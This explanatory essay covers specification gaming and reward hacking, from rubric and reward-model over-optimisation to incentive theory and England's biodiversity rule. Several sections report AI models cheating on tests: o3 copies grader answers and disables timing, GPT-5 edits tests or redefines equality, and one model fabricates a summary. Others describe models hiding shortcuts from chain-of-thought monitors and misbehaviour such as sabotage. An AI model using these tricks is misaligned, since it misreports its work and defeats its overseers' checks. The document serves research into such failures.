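Developers can skip human judges when a program can check the work. For example, they run a model's code against a set of tests and reward the model when the code passes. Such a check is easy to run and consistent, but it covers only what its author thought to include. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a set of small tasks, one of which had an empty instruction file. A program would check only that every task had an answer in the right format, and this information was available to the models. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

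### A rubric and its arithmetic

When no program can check the work, developers can write a rubric (a list of criteria with points) and have another model score it. Suppose a factory trains a chatbot for its staff with the rubric below and a pass mark of 8. A worker writes that the compressor reads 155°F, the limit is 150°F, and an order is late, and asks whether the line can run until the end of the shift.

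| Criterion | Points available | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the worker's situation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Explains the relevant facts | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives at least three practical steps | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mentions a safety precaution | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The long answer contains sympathy about the late order, a correct explanation that the limit protects the seals, and advice to clean the filters, open the vents, log the temperature every ten minutes and wear gloves. It doesn't include an instruction to stop the line, so the worker carries on and the seals burn. The short answer, "No. Shut it down now, because the seals fail not far above the limit," gets 5 points and fails.

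The rubric is a partial proxy. Its criteria are sensible and the marking is accurate, but it leaves out the one thing the worker needed, which was to be told to stop. Adding a 2-point criterion for this would not be enough, because the long answer would still win by 10 points to 7. The criterion would have to be worth more than 5 points to reverse the order, and the factory can only add it for questions it has thought of in advance. A chatbot trained on this rubric learns to sympathise and list steps in reply to everything, including questions that need one word.

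### Measuring over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised hard against a proxy for human judgement. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which was not used in the optimisation.

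They optimized for the proxy score in two ways, reinforcement learning and best-of-*n*. Best-of-*n* leaves the language model unchanged, has it write *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

To measure the pressure, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which shows how far the new answers have moved from those of the starting model. For each answer, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier it has become, and then averages over the new answers. If the starting model gave some answer 1% of the time and the optimised model always gives it, the KL is ln 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-*n*, the KL is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of the KL, these formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

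Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constant α mostly determines the early gain, and β determines how quickly the gain shrinks with distance. For best-of-*n*, the gain peaks where the slope α − 2β*d* is zero, at *d* = α/2β, and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.2, and gives the gain in standard deviations of the gold score.

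| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | 0.50 |

Most of the gain comes from the first hundred answers, but the proxy score rises all the way down the table. In the experiments, too, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

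Simple noise in the proxy would have slowed the gain without reversing it, as in the first hiring test. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the extremal effect, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in the comparisons, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

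The set-up has a large gap, which the paper acknowledges. The gold model is itself a proxy for people, so the curves leave out any error where the gold model, or the human labels behind it, differs from what people want. The gold and proxy models also shared an architecture and may have shared mistakes, in which case the real decline would be steeper than the measured one. The models being trained were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the formulas may not hold for models that can.

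Later work has extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much pressure a given amount of data can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

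√min(ln *M*, *K*)

The gain is limited by either the number of comparisons or how far the model may move from its starting point, whichever is more restrictive, and relaxing the other brings no benefit. Adding comparisons raises the limit slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln *M* from 2.53 to 3.55, so 500 times the data supports a gain only about 40% larger. The experiments support the slow growth more strongly than its exact form. For the smallest reward model, ln *M* without the square root fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992).

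### Sudden shifts

Developers may get less warning of trouble than the smooth curves from Gao and colleagues suggest. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty scores for simulated tasks such as controlling traffic and giving insulin, and trained agents of increasing size on them. In five cases larger agents did worse on the true goal, and in four of those the drop came suddenly, with a change in behaviour.

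In one case, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The goal was a short average journey time, and the score was the average speed of all the cars. Small agents merged, slowing the traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped on the slip road and stayed there, which scored well because the other cars could keep moving quickly. In a hypothetical example with 20 cars, if merging slows them all to 50 mph, the average speed is 50 mph. If one car stops and the other 19 drive at 60 mph, the average is 57 mph, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

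Only one of the four misweighted scores led larger agents away from the intended goal, compared with four of the five that measured something else or looked at only part of the road. The agents were tiny by current standards and the researchers had deliberately put the faults in the scores, so the experiment does not show how common sudden shifts are. But it shows that good behavior by a weaker agent is poor evidence that a stronger one will behave well under the same score.

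### Frontier models that cheat on tests

By 2025, researchers no longer had to plant faults in a test to see a model exploit them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on software and research tasks. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote one that searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled the timing, so the program appeared to take almost no time.

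METR caught o3 reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. On a second set, where o3 could read the whole scoring program, it did so more than 43 times as often, including in every run of one task. The overall rates are probably underestimates, because METR's two detection methods each missed cases that the other found.

Unlike the agent in the traffic simulation, o3 could apparently identify what its users intended. When METR asked it ten times whether the plan for the graphics program matched the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On another task, changing the instructions made little difference. The model planned to hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt said not to cheat, and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended. Each figure is based on 20 runs, so the differences could easily be due to chance, but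 a large effect would have been visible.

It can be hard to decide what counts as cheating in such findings. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making tests that a model can pass only by cheating. They took coding tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For instance, the instructions might ask for a function that returns 2 while the test checks for 3. They told models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any flaw, so a model that passed had broken these rules.

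OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks based on real software projects when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected result, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

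On the short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when a loose prompt asked for a correct function and for all the tests to pass, but only 1% of the time with the strict prompt. Part of the apparent tendency to cheat may therefore be a choice between conflicting instructions. The strict prompt may have worked better than METR's prompts because it also gave the model another way to finish, while METR's only forbade cheating. On the real software projects, though, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

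*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often models cheat when they could succeed honestly, which tests with impossible tasks can't show. It gave 13 models solvable tasks with shortcuts available, such as a file containing the answers. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so by the rule of three, a model that scored zero could still have a true rate of a few per cent.

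DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, cheated 0.6% of the time. All of the two models' later training differed, so this comparison alone can't isolate the cause. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Exploitation rose in all four, by 32% to 170%. It roughly quadrupled on coding tasks, where much of the training takes place, and rose by 43% elsewhere. Training on scores is therefore probably a cause, though the size of its effect varies greatly with the method and the test.

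Cheating also makes measurements of what models can do unreliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same tools, and its estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted the runs where the model cheated.

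| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the published summary, although METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions. In the model's system card, as quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

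### Whether the habit spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on coding tasks can also make a model dishonest or destructive elsewhere. They told a model about some hacks, either in its prompts or by training it on invented documents, and then trained it on Anthropic's real coding tasks, where the hacks worked. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, summarise the outcome as strong and consistent misbehaviour across all the tests, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. According to Rogero, later training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

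Outsiders could not check this directly because the models and tasks were private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models and coding problems with three known hacks. Passing the tests earned 4 points and using the right format earned 1, so a model that cheated successfully could score 5 points, while one that tried honestly and failed could score at most 1.

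All four models learned to hack when their prompts described the hacks, even though the prompts also asked them not to. The wider misbehaviour was uneven. In one of the worst runs without such prompts, a small model that had learned about the hacks from invented documents misbehaved 12.8% of the time, averaged over six tests. About 10.8 of those 12.8 points came from a single test, in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time. In two of the models, misbehaviour had increased after they read the documents but before any reinforcement learning, so hacking cannot have caused all of it.

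Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a wide range of coding tasks with flaws to discover. Both models learned to cheat often. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. But both models scored about zero on the same six tests of wider misbehaviour, except for one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training too. The result was the same when GPT-OSS was told during training that cheating was profoundly unsafe, so that it could score well only by disobeying.

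Learning to cheat does not reliably make a model worse in other ways. The invented documents are one plausible reason for the difference, since they may teach a model to associate reward hacking with bad character. Yudelson and Ivanov also suggest that their training may have been too weak, or the hacks too varied to form a single habit. Nobody has yet shown which of these explanations is right.

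### A faulty score or a different goal

Training can also go wrong when the score is sound. Maier and colleagues point out that a limited set of examples always fits many rules, and a model may learn the wrong one. If nearly every insect in the training photographs sits on a leaf, a model can score well by looking for leaves instead of insects.

Rogero describes a case in which Zech and colleagues trained models to find pneumonia in chest scans, and the models learned to recognise scans from hospitals with a lot of pneumonia. The models did much worse on scans from hospitals they hadn't seen in training. Rogero calls this reward hacking, but the label doesn't fit well, because the score rewarded correct diagnoses, which is what doctors want. The selection of scans let the models score well by recognising the hospital.

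A developer can tell whether the score is faulty or the model learned the wrong thing by applying the same score to the bad behaviour in a new setting. The car that stops on the slip road still scores well on average speed, so the score is at fault and the developer has to change it. The pneumonia models score poorly at a new hospital, so the score is sound and the models learned something else. More varied training examples may be enough to fix that.

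The two often occur together. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its results on METR's tests, so its cheating there was probably a habit that faulty scores had rewarded in training. It is less clear what such models have learned. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward, because on unfamiliar tasks the models often gave up after trying one exploit or never looked for the scoring file. Rogero cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that suggests the opposite for o3, which favored the grader over human wishes when the two conflicted, and did so more as its training went on.

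### Whether more capable models hack more

Pan and colleagues' results, and GPT-5's on the impossible tests, suggest that reward hacking grows with capability, but there are many exceptions. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model reached its peak at almost the same distance as a smaller one. In one of Pan and colleagues' nine cases, an aeroplane game, larger agents did better on both the faulty score and the true one. On ImpossibleBench, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7. Rogero cites SpecBench, a 2026 test of long coding tasks, which found less hacking among more capable models.

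More capable models have more ways to cheat, since a weak model could not have found the grader's answer in memory. How often a model cheats also depends on its training, which developers change between versions, and on how hard the task is. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Claude models had some of the lowest cheating rates in studies by Thaman and by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, but Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of runs on an early version of one of METR's harder tests.

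A model's cheating rate can fall just because it finds fewer of the tasks too difficult, while its tendency to cheat stays the same. Suppose every version of a model cheats on half of the tasks it can't solve honestly and on none of the others. An old version that can't honestly solve 40% of a benchmark cheats on 20% of it. A new version that can't honestly solve 10% cheats on 5%, which looks like an improvement in honesty. On a harder benchmark where it can't honestly solve 80%, the new version cheats on 40%.

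ImpossibleBench removes this difficulty because no model can solve its tasks honestly. The newer Claude models' lower cheating rates there therefore can't come from better honest solutions. Unless those models recognised the trap, their lower rates are better evidence of a real change in behaviour than a falling rate on ordinary tasks.

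## How inspection changes the failures

METR caught o3 copying the grader's answer because it could examine what the model's program did as well as its score. Anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that o3 writes very fast programs. Outsiders miss different failures depending on whether they can examine the rule, the process or the result. Inspection also changes behaviour. People and AI systems under pressure tend to improve whatever an inspector looks at, and some parts of a job are much easier to inspect than others.

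### When only part of the work is measurable

Around 1990, Americans were debating whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the tests. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an economic model in which both sides can be right, because a bonus affects both how much people work and how they divide their time.

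Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week and spends *a* hours on basic skills and *b* hours on thinking skills. The goal is to maximize √(*ab*), so neither skill is worth anything without the other, and the best split is five hours each, which gives a value of 5. The tests measure only basic skills. If the teacher cares only about money, even a tiny bonus for basic skills will lead them to spend all ten hours there, and the value of √(*ab*) will fall to zero.

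Most teachers care about their pupils too. Suppose this one values each point of the goal at £10. With a bonus of £5 for each hour of basic skills, the teacher chooses the split that maximises 5*a* + 10√(*ab*). If *p* is the bonus divided by £10, the goal equals 5/√(1 + *p*²).

| Bonus per hour of basic skills | Hours on basic skills | Hours on thinking skills | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
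| £5 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| £10 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| £20 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

Every bonus in the table does harm, because the teacher works ten hours whatever the pay. A bonus looks better if it also leads the teacher to work more. If the same teacher would work six hours with no bonus, eight with £5 and ten with £20, the goal would be 3, 3.6 and 2.2. The £5 bonus would then be the best of the three options, and the £20 bonus would be worse than no bonus.

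Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for the best bonus. When the test measures basic skills without error, it reduces to

*B*₁ − *kB*₂

where *B*₁ is the value to the school of another hour of basic skills, *B*₂ is the value of another hour of thinking skills, and *k* is the number of hours of thinking skills that each extra hour of basic skills displaces. If *B*₁ is £20, *B*₂ is £30 and *k* is a half, the best bonus is £5, far below the £20 that the measured work is worth. If *k* is two-thirds, the best bonus is zero, and above that the school should discourage basic skills even though it values them. If preparing one kind of lesson makes the other easier, *k* is negative and the bonus should exceed £20. When the test contains random error and the teacher dislikes risk, the best bonus moves closer to zero.

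The model may explain why contracts for commercial buildings commonly reward builders for finishing on time while contracts for home improvements rarely do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, but a homeowner can easily measure only lateness, not attention to detail or helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a job done without such attention is worth nothing, the homeowner should pay a fixed sum with no reward for speed, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. They acknowledge another possible explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design and the original deadline would no longer apply. Similarly, factories that pay by the piece often inspect quality closely, and without inspection workers would have good reason to hurry.

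The case for a fixed wage assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide their effort among tasks as their employer wants. That is plausible for many teachers and builders, but it has no obvious counterpart in reinforcement learning, where giving every attempt the same score would leave nothing to reinforce. Schools can also split the job between people, an option the fixed-wage argument leaves out. Where the work allows it, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to somebody else.

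Some things are easier to measure than others, and this also affects which requirements people write. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives the example of the h-index, which the physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed as a measure of a scientist's contributions. A scientist has an index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Hirsch recommended it partly because anyone could compute it easily from an existing database. But scientists cite datasets and software less than they should, so a researcher who wants a permanent job may do better to keep data private and write more papers from it. New York's Buildings Department showed a similar preference for requirements that are easy to check when it opposed movable chairs, which improved plazas but were harder to check than a ledge.

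Ease of checking is still a legitimate reason to prefer one requirement to another, since nobody can enforce a requirement they can't check. But when a writer drops an important property because it is hard to check, later readers may assume it never mattered. The writer could at least warn managers against attaching a large bonus to the remaining requirements by noting in the specification that "we left out advice and courtesy because we could not measure them."

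### Inspecting the rule

When a government or company publishes a rule, outsiders can find faults that its writer missed or preferred to ignore. Anyone who read New York's 1961 zoning text could see that it rewarded plazas for their area, regardless of seating. Critics could object that the health care models predicted patients' costs instead of their needs, a fault that would have been much harder to establish from the list of selected patients alone.

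People also know what to aim at once a measure is published. Manheim describes a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of their grade will depend on how many questions they ask. Pupils then ask pointless questions, which take time away from everyone's learning. If the teacher had counted questions secretly, the count might have remained a fair sign of interest, at least until a pupil found out.

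The damage done by disclosing a rule depends largely on what the rule counts. A lender might give applicants 10 points for each year they paid their bills on time, and another 10 for applying on a weekday morning, because morning applicants have defaulted less often. The pass mark is 40. Once the lender publishes the rule, an applicant with three good years can either pay on time for another year or apply on a weekday morning. Nearly everyone will choose the morning, so three good years are in effect enough to pass, and the time of application no longer helps predict default.

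If the score counted only on-time payments, the same applicant would have to keep paying bills on time for another year, which is roughly what the lender wants. Some applicants might neglect debts that the lender can't see, but the response would mostly help. Publication therefore harms a merely correlated proxy much more than a partial one. A writer who is afraid to publish a rule should check whether it relies on something merely correlated with the goal, like the weekday mornings.

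There is a reasonable argument for keeping people uncertain about what will be rewarded. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) studied an employer who wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, when only the worker knows which is easier. Under the opaque schemes they studied, the worker doesn't know which task will bring the larger reward.

A simple version uses the same ten hours and the same goal, √(*ab*). The worker finds task A slightly less tiring. If the employer pays £10 an hour for either task, the worker spends all ten on A, earns £100 and leaves the goal at zero. Suppose instead that the employer will toss a coin after the work is done and pay £20 an hour for one task and nothing for the other. Ten hours on A would bring either £200 or nothing, while an even split would bring £100 for certain. A worker who dislikes risk might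 settle on six hours of A and four of B, which brings £120 or £80 and raises the goal to 4.9.

The worker will want higher average pay to accept the remaining gamble. A worker who didn't mind risk would ignore the coin and spend all ten hours on A, since the average pay is £100 either way. Ederer and colleagues find that opacity makes effort more balanced but exposes the worker to more risk, and they identify conditions in which an opaque scheme is better overall than a transparent one.

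This result gives less support to secret rules than it may seem. In the example, the worker knows both tasks, both rates of pay and the odds, and is uncertain only about how the coin will land. An exam with a published syllabus and unseen questions works the same way. A lender that hides which facts about people it counts is different, because applicants can't spread their effort across criteria they don't know about.

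Secrecy can also seem unfair. With the coin toss, two workers who did identical work could earn £120 and £80. Manheim says that candidates for a permanent university post distort the measures less if they don't know which ones a committee will use, but they may reasonably feel that the committee has treated them unfairly. People may also stay out of a competition if they suspect that the judging is crooked. In some settings, the law requires transparency.

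For decisions such as loans or welfare payments, the case for disclosure seems stronger than the case for secrecy. An applicant rejected on the basis of a secret score can't tell whether the score used the wrong income or whether the rule puts people like them at a disadvantage. Secrecy also rarely affects everyone equally. A consultant who has handled 500 applications can often infer the rule from the outcomes and sell it, while a person who applies once has to guess. When that happens, some applicants still game the rule, and those without a consultant are treated unfairly.

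Learned scores are opaque in another way, because often nobody can state the rule. The reward model for OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality rewarded goblins, although OpenAI had not written that rule into it. Publishing every number inside the model would not have given readers a rule they could criticise. To find the fault, somebody has to try many answers and see which ones score well.

Hiding the formula from a language model offers little protection as long as the model keeps receiving scores during training. Letting the model read the formula can still make cheating more common. o3 cheated far more often on the tasks where it could read the whole scoring program, although those tasks also differed in other ways. Developers may have good reason to hide the scoring program from the model while letting outside reviewers read it.

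### Inspecting the result: England's biodiversity rule

Even a rule that everyone can read may have no effect in practice. Since February 2024, most new developments in England have had to provide a "biodiversity net gain" of at least 10%. A statutory formula scores the habitat on a site before construction and the habitat that the developer promises afterwards, on the site or elsewhere. The second score must be at least 10% higher than the first.

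A simplified calculation with invented scores shows how much depends on the promise. Suppose that a habitat's value is its area multiplied by a score for its type and a score for its condition. A two-hectare field of ordinary grass in poor condition, with a type score of 2 and a condition score of 1, is worth 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 units. The developer needs 4.4. It builds on most of the field and promises 0.55 hectares of a more valuable grassland, with a type score of 4 and a condition score of 2, and 0.55 × 4 × 2 = 4.4. If that grassland only ever reaches poor condition, it is worth 2.2 units, and the 10% gain has become a 45% loss. (The official formula also discounts new habitat for delay and difficulty.)

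The council approves the plan before anyone can inspect the grassland, so the number it checks is a forecast. If all the promised value comes from new habitat, the developer must deliver at least 1/1.1, or about 91%, of that value just to avoid a loss.

The best evidence on delivery comes from an earlier system of planning conditions. For *Lost Nature* (Chapman, Tait and Postlethwaite, 2024), researchers visited 42 completed housing estates in five English planning areas and compared what they found with what the developers had agreed to provide. Only 53% of the ecological features in the planning conditions were there, according to the *Lost Nature report*, a summary by Wild Justice, the campaign group that paid for the work. The researchers could not find 83% of the "hedgehog highways" (gaps that let hedgehogs pass between gardens), 75% of the bird and bat boxes or 85% of the reptile refuges.

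Leaving out newly planted trees lowers the overall figure from 53% to 34%, according to *Lost Nature*, from the RTPI, the professional body for British town planners. The University of Sheffield's *New housing developments failing to protect wildlife* puts the shortfall in planned trees at 39%. If 61% of the trees and 34% of everything else were present, trees must have made up about 70% of the features counted (0.7 × 61% + 0.3 × 34% ≈ 53%), so the headline figure mostly reflects trees. It also gives a sapling the same weight as a bat box, and counts a bat box as present whether or not bats use it.

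The sponsor has an interest in the findings, and 42 estates can't represent all of England. The estates also received permission after 2012 under the older system, so they don't show how well developers comply with the 10% rule. But a surveyor can check for a hedgehog gap by looking at the fence, and the shortfall is too large to be explained by surveyors missing a few boxes. The findings are good evidence that councils can't assume developers have carried out an approved plan.

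Local planning authorities are responsible for enforcing these conditions. Wild Justice's *Lost Nature* (2025) describes a worrying gap in enforcement and warns that without changes the net gain "will exist only on spreadsheets". The incentives make that plausible. If the promised features cost £30,000 and a council visits one estate in 20, a developer who considers only money will install them only if the fine exceeds £600,000. If the council just orders the developer to install what is missing, skipping the work costs £1,500 on average and saves the developer £28,500.

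The government has since extended the rule to the largest projects. Mondaq's *BNG For Energy And Infrastructure NSIPs* (2026) explains that developers of nationally significant infrastructure who apply from 2 November 2026 must also provide the 10% gain. They must submit a draft plan for managing and monitoring the habitat, and accept a legal duty to secure on-site gains for at least 30 years. Both requirements address a weakness of a single visit, which can confirm that a developer planted a tree but not that the tree will survive, though they depend on someone still reading the monitoring reports decades later.

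Other changes show how closely people watch the numbers. Since August 2026, sites of 0.2 hectares or less have generally been exempt if they contain no priority habitat, according to Freeths' *Environmental Law Update* (2026). The owner of a 0.21-hectare site now has a reason to draw a slightly smaller boundary. New national planning policy that month also told councils not to require more than 10% in their local plans, which nearly turned the minimum into a maximum. In November, Lifescape, a rewilding organisation that had threatened legal action, said the government had clarified that councils can still aim higher.

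Inspecting results exposes undelivered promises that reading the rule would not reveal, but it also encourages people to concentrate on what will be visible on the day of the inspection. A developer who expects a visit in the first summer has more reason to plant fast-growing trees by the entrance than to prepare the soil for a meadow that will take ten years to establish. Good results can also hide how they were achieved. Holmstrom and Milgrom recount that in 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught having given pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

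### Inspecting the process

Checks on the process can catch that kind of cheating. Inspectors of English ambulance services found "corrected" response times by examining the records behind the percentages. Process checks are also useful when the result will arrive too late to act on. With one, a factory manager could find out today that the crew has moved the sensor, instead of learning next month that the seals have burnt.

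Their drawback is that people can follow a procedure, or appear to follow it, without doing the work well. If a hospital judges its nurses by whether they complete a safety checklist, they will complete it, but some will make each check carefully while others tick all the boxes at the end of the shift. A hospital that disciplined everyone who reported a mistake would probably receive fewer reports, and its managers might wrongly conclude that the wards had become safer.

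Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which gives developers an unusual chance to inspect the process. This text sometimes includes a plain statement that the model intends to take a shortcut, so developers have people or other models check it for signs of trouble. Developers may naturally want to go further and train the model not to write such statements.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have reported a large improvement, but a fall in open discussion doesn't show whether shortcuts fell overall, or by how much.

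A model can learn to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning without any intention to deceive. Suppose, for illustration, that passing a task earns 10 points and that an honest attempt passes half the time, for an average of 5. A shortcut always passes, but the model loses 4 points if its reasoning mentions the shortcut. A shortcut then scores 6 if the model mentions it and 10 if it doesn't. Doubling the penalty to 8 lowers the score for a mentioned shortcut to 2, below the average for honest work, but an unmentioned one still scores 10. To favour honest work, the developer would have to penalise the shortcut itself, which means detecting it in the model's actions.

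The penalty also makes clean reasoning weaker evidence that a run is honest. For example, if a model cheats in 20% of its runs and mentions it in 90% of those, the monitor flags 18% of runs. The model cheats without mentioning it in another 2%, so a run with clean reasoning has a 2.4% chance of being dishonest (2 out of 82). If, after training with the penalty, the model cheats in 15% of runs and mentions it in only 40% of those, the monitor flags 6% of runs. Alarms have then fallen by two-thirds but cheating by only a quarter, and the chance that a run with clean reasoning is dishonest has risen to 9.6% (9 out of 94).

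Google presents the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. In its safety report, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google commits not to train directly against its monitors or use their output as a training signal. It does use their findings to repair faulty training tasks. This distinction makes sense because if a monitor finds that a task's answer file is readable, blocking access to it removes the shortcut for every later attempt, whether or not the model would have mentioned it.

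A developer can break such a policy by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and went unnoticed long enough to affect two other models.

Written reasoning is an incomplete record even without such accidents. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Later research by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava complicates the finding, because a hint can shape the written steps without being named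 in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that omitted the hint counted as faithful by other measures, so an omission is weaker evidence of concealment than it looks.

A monitor does not always do better with more to read. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, which Exame also describes, one OpenAI model missed 19% of another's violations when it saw only a log of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has explained the difference, and OpenAI's account does not give the number of cases. A plausible explanation may lead a monitor to accept an action that it would otherwise have flagged. In other tests, reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not, so this result is a reason to test each monitor with and without the reasoning rather than to stop reading it.

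### When the inspected sign becomes another proxy

In each of these cases, the inspector looks at a sign of good work, such as a completed checklist, a planted tree or a clean piece of reasoning. The sign becomes less reliable the easier it is to produce without doing good work, and the more someone gains by doing so.

The factory could put a paper seal across the bracket that holds the compressor's temperature sensor. An unbroken seal would be good evidence that the crew had not moved the sensor. If the company paid the cooling bonus only to crews with unbroken seals, crews would stop moving sensors. But they could still point a fan at the sensor without touching the seal. The seal would still be good evidence about movement, but it would not prove that the reading was accurate. Crews would find it much harder to cheat a check for burnt parts inside the compressor, but opening the compressor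 stops the line and may happen only after the damage is done.

Selection can also make a warning sign less reliable, even without a formal reward. Suppose an AI developer never trains on its monitor's alarms but makes 20 versions of a model and releases the one that raises the fewest. Some versions may raise fewer alarms because they behave better and others because their reasoning reveals less, and the choice favours both. Picking the best of 20 is mild pressure compared with training, which adjusts a model thousands of times, so the alarms may remain fairly reliable. They would become less reliable if the developer repeated the selection with every generation and built each one on the last winner.

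Inspectors respond to targets too. A council officer might have 100 hours a year to check whether developers have kept their promises about wildlife. Counting trees takes an hour per visit, and surveying a meadow takes five. If the officer's manager counts inspections, the officer will do 100 tree counts instead of 20 meadow surveys. The council can then report five times as many inspections, but developers will soon learn that nobody checks the meadows.

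## Limiting the damage and replacing a failed measure

The council could have predicted that an officer judged by the number of inspections would count trees and skip the meadows by asking how somebody could fit the most inspections into 100 hours. Remedies for a bad measure range from asking questions like that, which takes an afternoon, to replacing the measure, which took California seven years.

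### Testing a measure before adopting it

Manheim recommends "pre-gaming" a proposed metric, which means imagining how people would game it and adjusting it before it takes effect. The metric's writer looks for the easiest way to pass without serving the goal, and also for a case that serves the goal but would fail.

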